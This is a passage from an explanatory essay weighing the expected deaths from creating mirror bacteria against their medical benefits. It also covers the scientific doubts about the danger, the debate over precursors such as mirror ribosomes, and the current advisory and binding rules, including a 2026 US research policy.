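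As with the ferret experiments, mirror bacteria should be credited only with their extra benefit over the safer alternative. If mirror medicines would save 100,000 lives a year, and chemists could supply 95% of those medicines without any bacteria, mirror bacteria would save only 5,000 additional lives a year. The table shows how long mirror bacteria would take to save as many people as they would be expected to kill.

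| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | If bacteria get credit for all the medicines | If they get credit only for the extra ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 80 years | 1,600 years |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | About a month | About 19 months |

Counting all the medicines as a benefit of mirror bacteria overstates that benefit by a factor of twenty. If the WHO is right that chemists could make enough of the medicines without the bacteria, the extra benefit is close to zero, and even a one-in-a-million risk is too high. This is why people who disagree about the danger can still agree that nobody should make the bacteria.

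Mirror bacteria are at least a decade away, so they should be compared with the chemistry that could exist by then if the money they would have cost went into improving it. One can object that chemistry is a poorer alternative than the WHO assumes, because it is slow. The molecular biologist Ting Zhu, of Westlake University in China, reports that his group took nearly four years to make a single mirror-protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. If chemistry remained that slow, patients might never get the larger mirror proteins, though many promising drugs are much smaller than that fragment.

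Satisfying scientific curiosity is also a benefit, and Sandberg's physics experiment showed that a very small risk may be worth taking for lasting knowledge. But scientists can learn a great deal about how life works by building an ordinary cell from non-living parts, and Adamala and colleagues want most of that research to continue. The extra knowledge from a mirror cell would therefore have to justify the extra risk.

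### Doubts about the danger

Zhu (2025), in *Nature*, gives the most developed case against restricting research now. He thinks a mirror organism is far beyond present science. A cell has hundreds to thousands of kinds of components, and researchers can't yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts taken from living things. His group has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror *ribosome*, the machine that builds proteins, and is still years from succeeding. He argues that restrictions now would be premature, as a ban on alternating current would have been long before anyone electrified a city, and that if dangers this distant justified restrictions, they would also justify restricting much of biotechnology, physics and computer science.

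Mirror bacteria are still a long way off, which is a good reason not to panic but has little bearing on whether one would be safe once it existed. The comparison with electricity is also weak, because engineers could switch off and improve an early power station that electrocuted people nearby, whereas nobody could switch off a bacterium that had spread through the oceans. For the same reason, RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) rejects the usual approach of watching a technology develop and then managing its harms. A similar restriction in another field would be justified only if somebody could describe an equally plausible route to irreversible disaster and the benefits were equally small.

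Zhu also argues that a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do, because bacteria contain complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA. The point, which Zhu credits to a letter by R. Derda and others, matters because much of the evidence for immune evasion comes from isolated molecules.

David Perrin, a synthetic chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article exaggerated the danger, though he found the technical report more reasoned. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), he wanted more discussion of how the immune system could respond, the complex ways bacteria cause disease, and the many drugs that might help.

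The microbiologist David Relman, one of the 38, answers this kind of doubt by pointing to children born with immune defects so serious that they die young even with antibiotics. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, he says everyone would in effect have "a series of profound immune deficiencies" towards mirror bacteria. Drugs would probably help less than Perrin hopes, because most antibiotics are handed. The WHO expects only a few existing ones to work, and no antibiotic would save the world's plants.

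British science advisers raised a different doubt, according to kz24.news's Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026). Reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. Many germs cause disease by attaching to particular molecules on our cells, and a mirror germ might fail to attach for the same reason antibodies fail to attach to it.

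James Smith, another of the 38, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a mirror bacterium would only have to grow to cause harm, and that if it entered through a cut, it wouldn't need to attach to anything in particular. This is a good reply for infections of wounds and damaged tissue, but it is less convincing for a disease that spreads quickly from person to person, because a bacterium that can grow in one body may not reach the next. However, a bacterium that lived in soil and water could infect people repeatedly without passing between them.

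Neither side can settle these points yet. The US National Academies held a workshop on the subject in 2025. Their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a wide range of opinion on how the immune system would respond, and one participant's view that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat is lacking. But Cuéllar and colleagues report that a German government committee on biological safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings.

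The doubts about food, immunity and infection should lower the estimated risk, but they would have to lower it enormously to change the conclusion. If each of the three halved the 1-in-1,000 risk, it would still be 1 in 8,000, or a million expected deaths, and the benefit would be medicines that people could mostly get in another way.

Zhu objects to restricting the research that would come before mirror bacteria, but he doesn't defend making the bacteria themselves. He writes that it should be uncontroversial to prohibit anything of either handedness that could endanger health or the environment, and he belongs to a group of researchers who are voluntarily committing to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria.

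### Mirror ribosomes and other precursors

Almost everyone wants to keep allowing research on small mirror molecules. British experts at a meeting summarized by the Government Office for Science (2025) wanted a clear distinction between mirror components and anything that can replicate itself, because people call both "mirror life". A ban on everything under that name could stop work on new medicines and materials.

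The precursors between mirror molecules and a mirror bacterium are harder to judge. Adamala and colleagues want to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. Opinion is more divided on the mirror ribosome. Zhu expects that it would greatly speed up drug discovery by making many mirror peptides quickly. According to the WHO, some scientists think nobody should build one. At the National Academies workshop, one participant suggested it might be a red line, while another thought large technical obstacles might remain between a mirror ribosome and a living mirror organism.

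Comparing a technology to a safer alternative is harder when the alternative also makes the technology easier to develop. A mirror ribosome might produce mirror proteins, which chemists can make only slowly, without any living mirror bacterium. This would strengthen the case against creating the bacterium, but the ribosome would also make the bacterium easier to create.

A precursor's risk is how much it raises the chance that somebody makes a mirror bacterium, multiplied by how dangerous the bacterium would be. Suppose a mirror ribosome raises that chance by 5 percentage points, and medicines made with it would save 20,000 extra lives a year.

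- If the bacterium has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, the ribosome adds a risk of 1 in 20,000, or 400,000 expected deaths. It would take 20 years to save as many people.
- If the bacterium's risk is one in a million, the ribosome adds 400 expected deaths, and it would save as many people in about a week.

Disagreement about the danger matters little to the verdict on the bacterium, because the extra benefit is so small, but it matters a great deal to the verdict on the ribosome. The 5 points are also disputed, and they depend partly on politics, because a precursor is less dangerous if governments can reliably stop people from taking the remaining steps.

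Judging each precursor separately can miss their combined risk. Sebastian Oehm, a synthetic biologist whom Roberts quotes, says that much of the enabling technology is developed for other reasons but still brings scientists closer to being able to make mirror life. Ten projects could each add an acceptable risk and together make the bacterium easy to build. This is the reason to set a limit somewhere in this sequence of steps, even if no single step looks much worse than the one before.

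Zhu instead proposes waiting to regulate until a checkpoint, when somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He thinks there would still be time then, because a mirror version would be much harder to make. Waiting would let scientists learn more, but the time left to regulate might be short. The Straits Times reports that in 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell isn't alive in the usual sense and falls short of Zhu's checkpoint, but it suggests that governments should draft the rules before anyone reaches it.

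### Recommendations and binding rules

Most of the official statements on mirror life are advice:

- The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". It recommends a global forum to define red lines.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium, according to The Straits Times.
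- RAND, an American research organisation, published a strategy in July 2026 for preventing the creation of mirror life by anyone, anywhere.
- The National Academies' proceedings summarise what individual speakers said and make no recommendations of their own.

None of these can stop a laboratory. Research funders have more power, because scientists need their money. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several in the United States have confirmed they won't fund work aimed at creating mirror life or have told grant holders to avoid enabling it. These measures affect only people who want their grants. Cuéllar and colleagues think that $500 million to $1 billion might speed up the creation of mirror bacteria, and some companies and private donors could afford that.

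The firmest rule so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which President Trump ordered in May 2025 and which appeared in July 2026. It starts from the position that the potential benefits of some research don't outweigh its potential risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". This is close to Sandberg's idea of missing commensurate benefits. The policy counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and prohibits federal funding for it. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

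Private work is mostly outside the prohibition. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report any dangerous research it does with other funds, but a company without federal money is only encouraged to adopt similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation.

No binding international rule specifically prohibits creating mirror life. A state that developed mirror bacteria for an attack would break the Biological Weapons Convention, but a laboratory that wanted to use them to make drugs could claim a peaceful purpose. This gap matters more for mirror bacteria than for most technologies, because a single laboratory that succeeded in making them, anywhere, could put everyone at risk. Scientists and officials discussed possible rules again in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026.

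The American policy requires an independent panel to review federally funded research that could *potentially* produce a dangerous result, which means that experts would see more than a trivial likelihood of that result. The policy doesn't mention ribosomes, so federal agencies, which have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance, will have to decide whether building a mirror ribosome counts as such research.
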